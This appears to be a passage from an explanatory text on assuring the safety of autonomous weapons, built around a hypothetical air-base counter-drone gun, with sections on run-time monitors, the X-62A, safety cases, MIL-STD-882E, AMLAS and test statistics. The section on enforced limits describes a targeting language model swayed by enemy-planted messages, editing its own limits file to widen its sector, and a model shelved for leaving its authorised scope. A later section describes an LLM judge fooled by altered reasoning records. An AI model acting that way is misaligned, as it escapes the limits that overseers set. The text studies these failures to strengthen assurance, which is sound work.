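The limit on lost links is the easiest for an enemy to exploit. Suppose the console sends the gun a short signal ten times a second, and the monitor holds fire if none arrives for two seconds. If the gun fires ten shells a second, it could fire 20 after the link fails and the operator can no longer stop it. When twenty drones arrive together, the gun has only two seconds for each, so it could finish an engagement without supervision. A shorter delay would reduce that risk, but brief interference would then stop the gun more often.

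A buried cable would protect the gun from jamming, which is routine in Ukraine, but a bomb could still cut the cable. A mobile weapon that loses contact could return to base, circle until the link recovers, or complete an attack on a target its operator has already chosen. Completing the attack makes jamming less useful to the enemy, but nobody could call it off if a bus stopped beside the target.

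Navigation matters for the gun mounted on a lorry, though little for the one bolted to a concrete base. If the lorry's recorded heading is wrong by five degrees, the whole sector turns by the same angle and its far edge moves by about 175 metres. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because the weapon may not detect them. The monitor could compare the satellite position with the lorry's own motion sensors and hold fire if they disagree.

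Holding fire satisfies all the gun's limits at once, so they never require contradictory actions. A flying weapon is harder to make safe because its limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate monitors handle these dangers, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. A single monitor that considers both could find a manoeuvre that avoids them, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. An operator who aborts an attack by a circling munition faces a similar conflict, because the munition still has to come down somewhere and there may be only towns within its range.

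Users may disable or bypass a monitor that intervenes too often. The requirements for Auto GCAS put preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Auto GCAS does have an off switch, which increased pilots' trust. The gun's operator cannot have an off switch for the limit on crewed aircraft, because only the headquarters may relax that limit. If the monitor often blocks good shots, the crew will look for a way around it, so the monitor's designers have to keep false alarms rare.

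The two systems also need opposite responses to a failed sensor. Auto GCAS disables itself, because false data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground and a pilot is normally still in control. If the gun's monitor disabled itself, the main software could fire without any check, so the monitor has to block every shot until someone repairs the sensor.

### Learned flight control on the X-62A

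The US Air Force uses the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test learned flight control under independent safety limits. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had machine-learning agents fly the X-62A in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

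The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which DefenseScoop (2024) dates to between December 2022 and September 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a safety trip system. The laboratory says the system's design let engineers update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. This was probably possible because the safety of each flight depended on the trip system and the pilots rather than on the agent. An uncrewed aircraft would not have safety pilots on board.

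The school ran two more sets of tests in April 2026. In one, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. That total comes from the company that supplied both the sensor and the agents, and it does not show how often the safety limits intervened.

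The other set, called HAVE HOLIDAYS, bears more directly on run-time assurance. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school tested stronger safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users, and installed an agent from an outside supplier. An air force that buys agents from several companies would want the same limits to hold for all of them. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. According to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*, the tests came as the air force neared a possible choice between designs for the second stage of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters.

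The X-62A results support using learned software to fly a combat aircraft within limits. They are much weaker evidence for letting the software choose targets, because everyone involved knew which aircraft was the target. Many flight limits concern the aircraft's own height, speed and position, which its instruments measure directly, whereas the most important limit on the gun depends on what another object is.

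### Errors that defeat both layers

Suppose the gun's classifier is wrong about 1 track in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 errors. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on 1 track in 10,000.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of the classifier's errors come from bad radar tracks, and that the monitor uses the same radar and misses all of them. Out of 10,000 tracks, the classifier is wrong about 100. The monitor misses the 20 errors caused by bad radar tracks and, on average, 0.8 of the other 80. Both layers therefore fail on 20.8 tracks in 10,000, or about 1 in 480, roughly twenty times the rate in the first calculation.

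In general, if the classifier's error rate is *e*, the share of its errors that also defeat the monitor is *s*, and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of the rest, the combined failure rate is:

*P* = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*].

With these numbers, a better monitor hardly helps. If it missed only 1 in 1,000 of the unrelated errors, the combined rate would fall from 1 in 480 to about 1 in 500. If engineers instead cut the shared errors from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the rate would fall to about 1 in 3,400. A reviewer should therefore ask what the two layers share, including sensors, clock, maps and power supply. Testers can estimate *s* by feeding bad radar tracks into the system and counting how many get past both layers.

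Even on separate hardware, a monitor can enforce a rule only as well as it can detect the facts the rule refers to. To protect the helicopter with the dead transponder, engineers could add microphones that pick up the sound of its rotors. These would not share the radar's faults, but heavy rain and the gun's noise would drown out some of the sound.

The base could also replace the rule with one based on the control tower's records. The tower records when each helicopter takes off and lands, so the monitor could block automatic fire whenever one is out, without having to recognise it. However, the operator would have to approve every shot during a long rescue, and a visiting helicopter that the tower did not expect would still be at risk.

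### Enforced limits and instructions

Engineers can also give a rule to an AI model as an instruction. Suppose the air force uses a language model to assign incoming drones to guns, and instructs it not to assign any gun a target outside that gun's sector. The instruction is only one of the model's inputs, and an ambiguous report or a message planted by the enemy could outweigh it. News outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If each gun's monitor enforces the sector limit, a bad assignment cannot make the gun fire outside its sector.

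The enforced limit has to cover every way the model could fire the weapon. If the model could edit the file that defines the sector, it could widen the sector and then give an order that the monitor would accept. Engineers would have to store the limits where the model cannot change them, which is an example of the protection that Sha requires.

Even then, the model could do harm without breaking a limit. It might aim all four guns at the same drone and let another through, even with every shot inside the correct sector. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents in military command, which inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them. The software around a model may constrain the effects of those weaknesses but does not eliminate them.

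Rules meant to limit escalation can only be given to the model as instructions, because the monitor has nothing to measure. If headquarters wants the guns not to fire on surveillance drones during a tense week, it can tell the model, but an officer would have to approve each assignment to ensure that the drones are not targeted.

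## Building the safety case

By this stage the programme office for the air-base gun has a proof about its run-time monitor, results from firing trials and a legal opinion with conditions. None of these alone shows that the gun is safe to use, so engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

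### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in service.

A checklist of completed tests doesn't show which safety claims the results support. Suppose one line reads "fly 40 crewed aircraft past the gun", and the testers tick it because the gun never tried to fire. If every flight took place in clear weather with a working transponder, the trial is some evidence that the gun won't fire on crewed aircraft in those conditions, but almost no evidence that it won't fire on a helicopter with a dead transponder in the rain.

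Checklists work well where long experience has shown which tests matter, as with proof-firing a gun barrel. They are riskier for a new kind of weapon, because nobody yet knows which tests the list should include.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The usual convention, Goal Structuring Notation, has separate symbols for assumptions and context, so a reader can see what each claim depends on. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. Its developers used this notation to break down the mission objective. They also drew bowtie diagrams, which put a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and show the barriers against each.

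British regulators have described what they expect in a safety case for an autonomous robot. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, from fields including nuclear power, railways and aviation. Participants wanted evidence about fallback modes as well as normal operation, explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. They also wanted developers to plan for foreseeable misuse by operators. They were discussing civilian inspection robots, but the same points apply to the gun. For example, its monitor and classifier share a radar, so they are not fully independent.

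### From the envelope to safety requirements

A safety case starts with the operating envelope, because every later claim applies only inside it. The gun's envelope limits it to its sector, requires an operator at the console, and allows automatic fire only when rain is below 8 millimetres an hour.

Engineers then list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. They can work forwards from a fault, asking what happens if the interrogator fails, or backwards from an accident, asking what would have to go wrong for the gun to shoot down a helicopter. They also need to talk to people outside the design team, such as a rescue pilot, who might know that crews sometimes forget to switch the transponder back on after maintenance.

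Next they rate how severe each accident would be and how likely it is. American programmes take their scales from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E. Its four severity categories run from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death. Its probability levels run from frequent to improbable, plus one for hazards that engineers have eliminated. An appendix gives example figures for the chance of an accident over an item's life. A chance of at least 1 in 10 is frequent, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is occasional, between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 is remote, and anything lower is improbable.

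Suppose helicopters pass the gun 1,000 times a year while it is in automatic mode, or 20,000 times over a 20-year life. On one pass in 1,000, the helicopter's transponder does not reply. The software labels one in 50 of these helicopters as a drone and proposes a shot. The monitor does not block these shots, because its rule on crewed aircraft excludes tracks that the software has identified as drones. The operator, who may have two seconds to decide, fails to stop half of them. The expected number of helicopters shot down is therefore 20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.2.

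Engineers could add the safeguard that blocks automatic fire whenever the control tower's records show a helicopter is out. If the tower does not know about one helicopter in 50, the safeguard would miss that helicopter. Engineers could also ask the air force to fit a second transponder to each helicopter, which would cut silent passes to one in 100,000.

| Design | Expected shootdowns in 20 years | Probability level | Risk, for a catastrophic accident |
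|---|---|---|---|
| Gun as first designed | 0.2 | Frequent | High |
| Tower records block automatic fire | 0.004 | Occasional | High |
| Tower records and second transponder | 0.00004 | Remote | Serious |

The estimate would have to fall by a further factor of 40 before the hazard counted as improbable and the risk as medium. The most effective remedies are also outside the gun, so a team that examined only the gun would miss them.

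These figures become safety requirements. The software may mislabel at most one silent helicopter in 50, and the tower must know about at least 49 helicopters in 50. If a requirement can't be met, the standard lists remedies in order of preference: eliminate the hazard by design, reduce the risk by changing the design, add protective devices, add warnings, and, as a last resort, rely on procedures and training, such as telling the operator to watch for helicopters.

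The team then gathers evidence for each requirement. No trial could directly confirm the overall estimate of one shootdown in 500 million passes, but testers can investigate a rate of one in 50. The team must also justify multiplying the fractions. For example, the operator's failure rate must come from trials with silent helicopters that the software has called drones, because trials with easy targets would give a misleadingly low figure.

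The team also has to record what remains uncertain. The estimate above depends on an unstated assumption that the operator, who approves each shot by hand while a helicopter is out, never approves a shot at the helicopter itself. If the operator approved one in 100 of the shots that the software proposed at silent helicopters, the estimate would roughly double. A hazard log should list each such doubt and name the person responsible for resolving it.

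The standard sets no numerical threshold for when a weapon is safe. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". American acquisition rules require more senior officials to accept greater risks. A programme manager may accept a medium risk, but a serious one goes to the executive above, and a high one to the service's acquisition executive. People outside the project should challenge the safety case before any of these officials decides.

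### More rigour as software gains control

Probability ratings suit parts that wear out, but software doesn't wear out, and a fault in it may do nothing for years until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Military Standard 882E therefore bases software work on the severity of the accident and the amount of control the software has. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call this use of control categories a unique feature of the standard. The FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, reprints the categories in *AC 450.141-1* (2020), its guidance on software for commercial space launches.

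| Software control category | What it means | Example on a gun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene in time | No monitor and nobody at the console |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to intervene, or an operator must act immediately on what the software displays | A separate monitor can block the shot |
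| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | The operator approves every shot, with further safeguards behind that approval |
| 4. Influential | Software supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | A display of expected flights |
| 5. No safety impact | Software has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety-related information | A stock list for spare parts |

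If an accident could kill someone, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of software in category 1 or 2, and run in-depth safety tests. Category 3 software doesn't require the code analysis, and category 4 software requires neither the code analysis nor the design analysis. If the team skips required work on software in category 1 or 2, the standard rates the hazard as high risk, even if the trials went well. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (JS-SSA, 2018), from the armed services' software safety authorities, gives guidance on carrying out these tasks.

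The word "autonomous" has different meanings in this standard and in Directive 3000.09. The gun is autonomous under the directive because its software chooses the target. Under the standard, the software's control category depends on whether something else can intervene in time. The monitor can stop a shot outside the sector, so category 2 fits that hazard. It cannot stop a shot at a helicopter that the software has labelled a drone, and an operator with two seconds to intervene is a doubtful safeguard, so category 1 seems more accurate there. A team would gain little by arguing for category 2, because both categories require the same work when the accident is fatal.

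That work suits a conventional program better than a trained classifier. An engineer could read every line of the code that runs the gun's image classifier and still learn little about which helicopters it will mistake for drones, because the classifier's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design safety into autonomous weapons according to Military Standard 882E. The current edition, Change 1, is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which a standards catalogue still listed as the latest in June 2026. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for acquisition staff, lists AI and autonomous weapon systems among the subjects a safety assessment must cover. A joint working group has been updating the standard since 2021, and its technical staff had identified 62 gaps by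 2024.

The American standard does not require a safety case in the British sense. If a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The safety assessment report is one of the optional tasks. A programme can therefore meet the standard with a hazard log and signed risk acceptances, without writing a connected argument that the system is safe.

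### Def Stan 00-056 and AMLAS

The British military standard, Defence Standard 00-056, is built around the safety case. It sets objectives for managing safety and mostly lets contractors choose their methods, provided they justify the result. Contractors supply safety information, which the Ministry of Defence uses in its own safety case for the equipment in service. Issue 7 dates from 2017, but the ministry revises its standards from time to time, so a contract should name the issue that applies. A companion standard, 00-055, covers software and other programmable parts.

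British practice also requires teams to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Even though the risk was already tolerable, a British team would have to fit the second transponder unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the lives that might be saved.

Neither standard explains in detail how to argue that a trained classifier is safe. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for this called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Version 1.1 dates from March of that year. It has six stages, and each produces a piece of the safety case. For the gun's classifier, they would work roughly like this:

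1. Engineers state what the classifier must do for the gun to be safe, such as mislabelling no more than one silent helicopter in 50.
2. They turn this into requirements for the model, including how well it must perform at each permitted level of rain and from each viewing angle.
3. They specify and collect the images, and set some aside for verification so that the developers cannot tune the model to them.
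4. The developers train the model and record why they chose its design.
5. Testers check the model against the requirements, using the images that the developers have not seen.
6. Engineers install it in the gun, test the whole system and watch for inputs unlike those they planned for.

AMLAS links an error rate on a set of images to a particular accident, which an ordinary accuracy score does not. It is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so it suits the gun's fixed classifier much better than software that learns during operation. It also cannot make up for missing data. If there are no photographs of a helicopter hovering nose-on in the rain, the third stage will expose the gap, but someone still has to take them.

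### Weapon safety boards

The American armed services have standing boards that review weapon safety. The navy's board, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, has its origins in a 1967 fire aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, in which 134 sailors died after a rocket launched by accident. According to the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the services' weapon safety specialists work in a joint group chartered by a Pentagon instruction on joint weapon and laser safety reviews.

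A programme office sends its board hazard analyses, test results and a list of the remaining risks. Specialists in explosives, fuzes and software question the staff, list the problems to fix, and recommend whether the programme should move to its next stage, such as a live firing or fielding. The board advises on the risk, but the responsible official decides whether to accept it.

These boards developed in response to accidents such as a rocket launching by itself or a shell exploding in storage. A gun that works as designed but mistakes a helicopter for a drone causes a different kind of accident. A board can examine that risk only if the package contains data on silent helicopters, so the programme office should ask the board early what it will want to see.

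Many autonomous systems outside weapons programmes never go through a formal review. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers whether their systems had gone through certification, and about ten of the 41 who answered (24 per cent) said yes. Although the paper dates from 2025, the developers answered between April and June 2019. Across the whole survey, 40 per cent of respondents worked in the space industry and only 13 per cent in the military. Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components they described used machine learning, and some respondents had worked on model-based software without autonomous functions.

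Respondents also meant different things by "certification". Some named NASA standards, others an internal standard or a guide to configuring computers securely. The survey is too small and too old to show how often today's autonomous weapons are certified, but it suggests that engineers who move from other industries into weapons work may never have had to defend a safety case. Only 56 per cent of the 36 respondents to another question said their team had verified safety at all, although nearly half of those who rated their system's criticality said a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

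### Part of a safety case for the gun

The gun's main safety claim is that it does not fire on crewed aircraft within its operating envelope. No amount of evidence could prove that it never will, so the team treats the claim as met if the expected number of crewed aircraft shot down over 20 years is below 0.0001. Helicopters are the hardest case because they are much easier to confuse with drones than large transport aircraft are.

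| Claim | Evidence so far | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Nearly every helicopter either answers the interrogator or appears in the tower's records | A year of radar recordings, compared with transponder replies and the tower's log | Visiting helicopters; crews who forget to switch on both transponders |
| **B. (weakest link)** The software labels no more than one silent helicopter in 50 as a drone, in every permitted condition | 40 passes by crewed aircraft, all in clear weather with working transponders; results on stored images | No passes by silent helicopters, none in rain, and few images of a nose-on hover |
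| **C.** The monitor blocks shots near aircraft that the software has not called drones, and all automatic fire while the tower has a helicopter out | Mathematical proof; radar accuracy trials; tests with deliberate faults | Helicopters that the radar misses or the tower does not know about |
| **D.** The operator stops at least half of the wrong automatic shots and rejects proposed shots at helicopters | Trials at the console | Whether operators do as well when tired or under attack |

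The team argues that a shootdown requires several failures at once. The helicopter must be silent and unknown to the tower, the software must classify it as a drone, and the operator must fail to stop the shot. The expected number of shootdowns, calculated above, is 0.00004, which meets the target. The team would also need to argue that nothing else could cause a shootdown, such as a shell fired at a drone hitting a helicopter behind it. Claim C covers that case only if the radar has detected the helicopter.

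Claim B is the weakest because it concerns helicopters that do not identify themselves by radio, and every aircraft in the trial did. If the software classified every such helicopter as a drone, the estimate would rise fiftyfold to 0.002, which is 20 times the safety target, and the risk would return to high.

The team can respond by strengthening the evidence or by narrowing the claim. It could unload the gun and fly helicopters past it with their transponders off, in light rain and at awkward angles. Until it has run those tests, the team could limit automatic fire to dry weather, or require the operator's approval for anything that moves as slowly as a hovering helicopter. A narrower claim is easier to support, but the gun would stop fewer drones.

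### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

The clear-weather flights are a simple example of sound evidence that no good argument connects to the claim. Richard and colleagues found the same weakness in the testing of AI agents for military command and control, the work of directing forces. They reviewed 240 practices from 26 public documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies, and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists to put the findings in context.

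They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The gun, with its fixed classifier, falls outside their study, but some of the assumptions are doubtful for it too:

| Assumption behind established tests | How an AI agent weakens it | The air-base gun |
|---|---|---|
| A few tests can represent each class of behaviour | It combines actions in new ways | Doubtful for camera images, sound for simple limits such as the sector |
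| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult | Sound for the list of sensors, but the enemy influences what they detect |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | It may gain tools or other agents after approval | Sound until the base adds a sensor or another gun |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Small variations build up from step to step | Mostly sound |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same | Doubtful if the gun keeps a map of birds |
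| The objective is fixed | It changes its own priorities | Sound, because people set the target list |
| Tests of components predict how the whole behaves | Agents act on each other's unpredictable messages | Doubtful where the classifier and monitor share a radar |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It works quickly and its reasoning is hard to follow | Doubtful when twenty drones arrive together |

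One of the study's scenarios shows how component tests can mislead. A planning system assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables, so the fault appears only when someone combines them. In another scenario, a system passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next and mixes its own guesses with observations. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

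Experiments by other researchers give some support to the point about components. In one that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. That experiment did not involve a military system.

In place of broad claims about an agent's behaviour, the study proposes ten narrower ones. Three concern what the agent may do:

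- People trust it only for a defined role and context.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out.

Another three concern change over time:

- Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation.
- They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether the agent was right to adapt.
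- Authorised corrections reach everything that depends on the corrected information, soon enough for the mission.

The last four concern agents that work together:

- Testers establish confidence in the whole group, instead of inferring it from tests of each member.
- They can observe and test the messages that pass between agents.
- They can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread.
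- They can detect and describe behaviour that arises only in the group.

The study proposes no claims about human supervision, because supporting them would require experiments on operators, which its sources do not cover. Many of the methods for supporting the other claims are immature. For example, some developers use one AI model to judge records of another's actions. In one experiment, researchers changed only the second model's recorded reasoning, not its actions, and the judge's false positives rose by as much as 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring a system's behaviour than to certifying it.

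The study's main conclusion is that a programme can complete every required test and still provide no sound reason to expect the fielded system to behave as the tested one did. This conclusion rests on reasoning about the properties of agents, without tests of any military system. Secret programmes may also use better methods than the public documents describe. The study therefore identifies a gap in published practice but does not show that any particular system is unsafe.

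The findings apply directly to weapons that an agent directs. If the base used a language model to assign drones to its four guns, it would need a safety case for the whole arrangement as well as one for each gun. The overall case would include claims about how the model divides the targets and what happens when its memory is wrong. For a single gun with a fixed classifier, the narrower claims about a defined role and enforced rules carry over best, and the gun already has both.

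### Nimrod and the risk of confirmation bias

Safety cases can fail badly even for familiar equipment. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel probably ignited on a duct carrying very hot air.

BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who worked on the Nimrod's largely assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

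Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the safety case method encourages confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. A longer document does not correct this bias and may make matters worse, because few senior officials will read hundreds of pages closely enough to find the weak claim.

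The Nimrod team drew the wrong conclusion from decades of flying experience, and the air-base gun's team has much less experience to draw on. If the gun's team already believes that the gun can recognise helicopters, it will see 40 flights without an attempted shot as confirmation and may not ask why every transponder was working.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. He also wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to do more of the work of preparing them, instead of leaving it to outside contractors. His review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, to regulate military flying independently of the people who run the aircraft programmes.

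Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have proposed a similar method, eliminative argumentation. The team lists every reason to doubt a claim and becomes more confident only as it removes those doubts. For claim B, the list would start with silent helicopters, rain and nose-on hovering. The 40 clear-weather flights would not increase the team's confidence, because they would remove none of these doubts.

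Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest that reference cases could help developers prepare new safety cases efficiently and follow good practice. Used as templates, they can help a team remember to consider fallback modes, for example. But the team may also be tempted to copy an argument from another weapon whose sensors fail in different ways.

Independent challenge probably matters most, but QinetiQ's role shows that hiring an outside adviser is not enough. Whoever challenges the gun's safety case would need access to the raw data, time to study it, and the power to ask for new trials. The programme manager should not be able to end the reviewer's contract because the findings are unwelcome. These conditions are hardest to meet when a base is losing aircraft to drones every week, since each new trial delays the gun.

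## What a given number of tests can prove

The air-base gun's safety case still needs trials with silent helicopters to show that the software labels no more than one in 50 of them as drones. Testers can use statistics to calculate how many passes they need, but the calculation relies on assumptions that tend not to hold in combat.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let *p* be the fraction of silent helicopters that the software mislabels. It gets a single pass right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent passes right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is very small, a clean record would take remarkable luck, so testers conclude that the true failure rate is below *p*. They usually accept a 5 per cent chance of being fooled by luck, which they call 95 per cent confidence:

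(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 passes without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. For a small failure rate *p*, the number of passes needed is about 3 ÷ *p*.

If one pass fails, testers have to allow for luck that produces either no failures or exactly one, so the condition becomes:

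(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a rate below 1 per cent, this takes 473 passes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| 2 per cent (one in 50) | 149 | 236 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a misleading result. If a factory built many guns that each failed in exactly 1 per cent of trials, and testers gave each gun 299 trials, about one gun in 20 would finish without a failure.

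The gun's earlier trials now look like weaker evidence. Forty clean passes by crewed aircraft rule out only a failure rate above about 7 per cent, or one aircraft in 14, even in the easy conditions of the test. A gun that stops only 90 per cent of drones in the long run would match or beat the trial's result of 93 out of 100 about one time in five.

Even an error rate of 1 per cent is high for a weapon that makes many decisions. Over 1,000 engagement decisions, each to fire or hold fire, the gun would get about ten wrong on average, and its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1 per cent, it would get one wrong on average and have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

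The safety case's overall estimate is one shootdown in 500 million passes. Confirming it would take about 1.5 billion passes without a shootdown, or about 2,850 years at one pass a minute.

### Every condition multiplies the trials

A gun can have a low average failure rate and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose six factors affect how a helicopter appears to the gun: rain, light, viewing angle, distance, speed and radio interference. If testers try each factor at four levels, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent in every combination, they would need 299 passes in each, or about 1.2 million in total. At 50 passes a day, that would take 67 years.

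Six factors is a short list. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists nine or more for weather alone, then adds terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. Fifteen factors with four levels each give more than a billion combinations, and twenty give more than a trillion.

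Conventional weapons operate in the same complicated world, but a human operator notices unfamiliar conditions and adjusts. In an autonomous weapon the software has to do this, so testers have to find out whether it can. With conventional weapons, testers can also use physics to estimate results between tests. If they know where a shell lands when fired at 1 kilometre and at 2, they can calculate roughly where it lands at 1.5. No comparable theory predicts how a trained classifier will classify a helicopter seen from halfway between two tested angles.

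### Getting more from each trial

American defence regulations require testers to use scientific methods of test design. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, also requires them to define what makes a test adequate. They might measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or check whether the test data contain the combinations of features that the weapon will meet in service.

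In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once according to a plan, so that every pass provides information about all of them. Suppose they record the classifier's score on each pass, instead of only whether it was right. If the six factors acted separately, a model of that score would have 19 unknowns, one for the average and three for each factor. Letting every pair of factors interact would add 135. Testers could estimate all 154 from a few hundred well-chosen passes, without trying every combination.

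The saving depends on the assumption that three or more factors rarely combine to produce an effect that can't be predicted from the pairs. That assumption is risky for the gun, because its classifier might cope with any two of rain, dusk and a nose-on view but fail when all three occur together.

In combinatorial testing, testers choose trials so that every combination of levels for, say, any three factors appears at least once. Six factors with four levels each give 1,280 such combinations, but each pass covers 20 of them, so a carefully arranged set of 64 passes covers them all. This works well for ordinary programming errors, which a few conditions can trigger and which recur whenever those conditions do. But a classifier may fail on only one pass in 50 under the same conditions, and a single trial of each combination would probably miss that. Combinatorial testing is therefore better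 at finding faults than at measuring how often they occur.

In sequential testing, testers use early results to choose the next tests. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, then saving expensive trials for conditions where the outcome is uncertain. Testers learn little from a case that the weapon will obviously pass or fail. But they must trust the cheap tests to identify the hard cases, and they cannot treat the failure rate on cases chosen to be hard as the failure rate in service.

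Testers also need to fix the stopping rule beforehand. Suppose a team plans 299 test runs, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473. If it accepts either no failures in 299 runs or one failure in 473, a gun with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent. Each further extension would raise that chance unless the team tightened its acceptance limits to compensate.

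Bayesian methods combine the trial results with what testers already believe. Suppose they start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After 298 clean passes, they can say there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent, which is the statement most officials want. If they judge that earlier evidence is worth 200 clean passes, they need only 98 more. The method assumes that this judgement is right. If the earlier evidence came from trials in dry weather, the team has counted it as 200 clean passes in the rain without making those flights. Reviewers can ask to see the result with a less favourable starting belief.

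Shared data could supply some of that earlier evidence for counter-drone weapons. In March 2026 a Pentagon task force released standard guidelines for testing them, and the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* (2026) says the full unclassified version is public. According to the U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (2026), testers first applied the standards at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania, and the results are available to all the services. Common methods make results easier to compare, but a hundred engagements by another gun with a different camera would still add little to this gun's safety case.

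### What simulation adds

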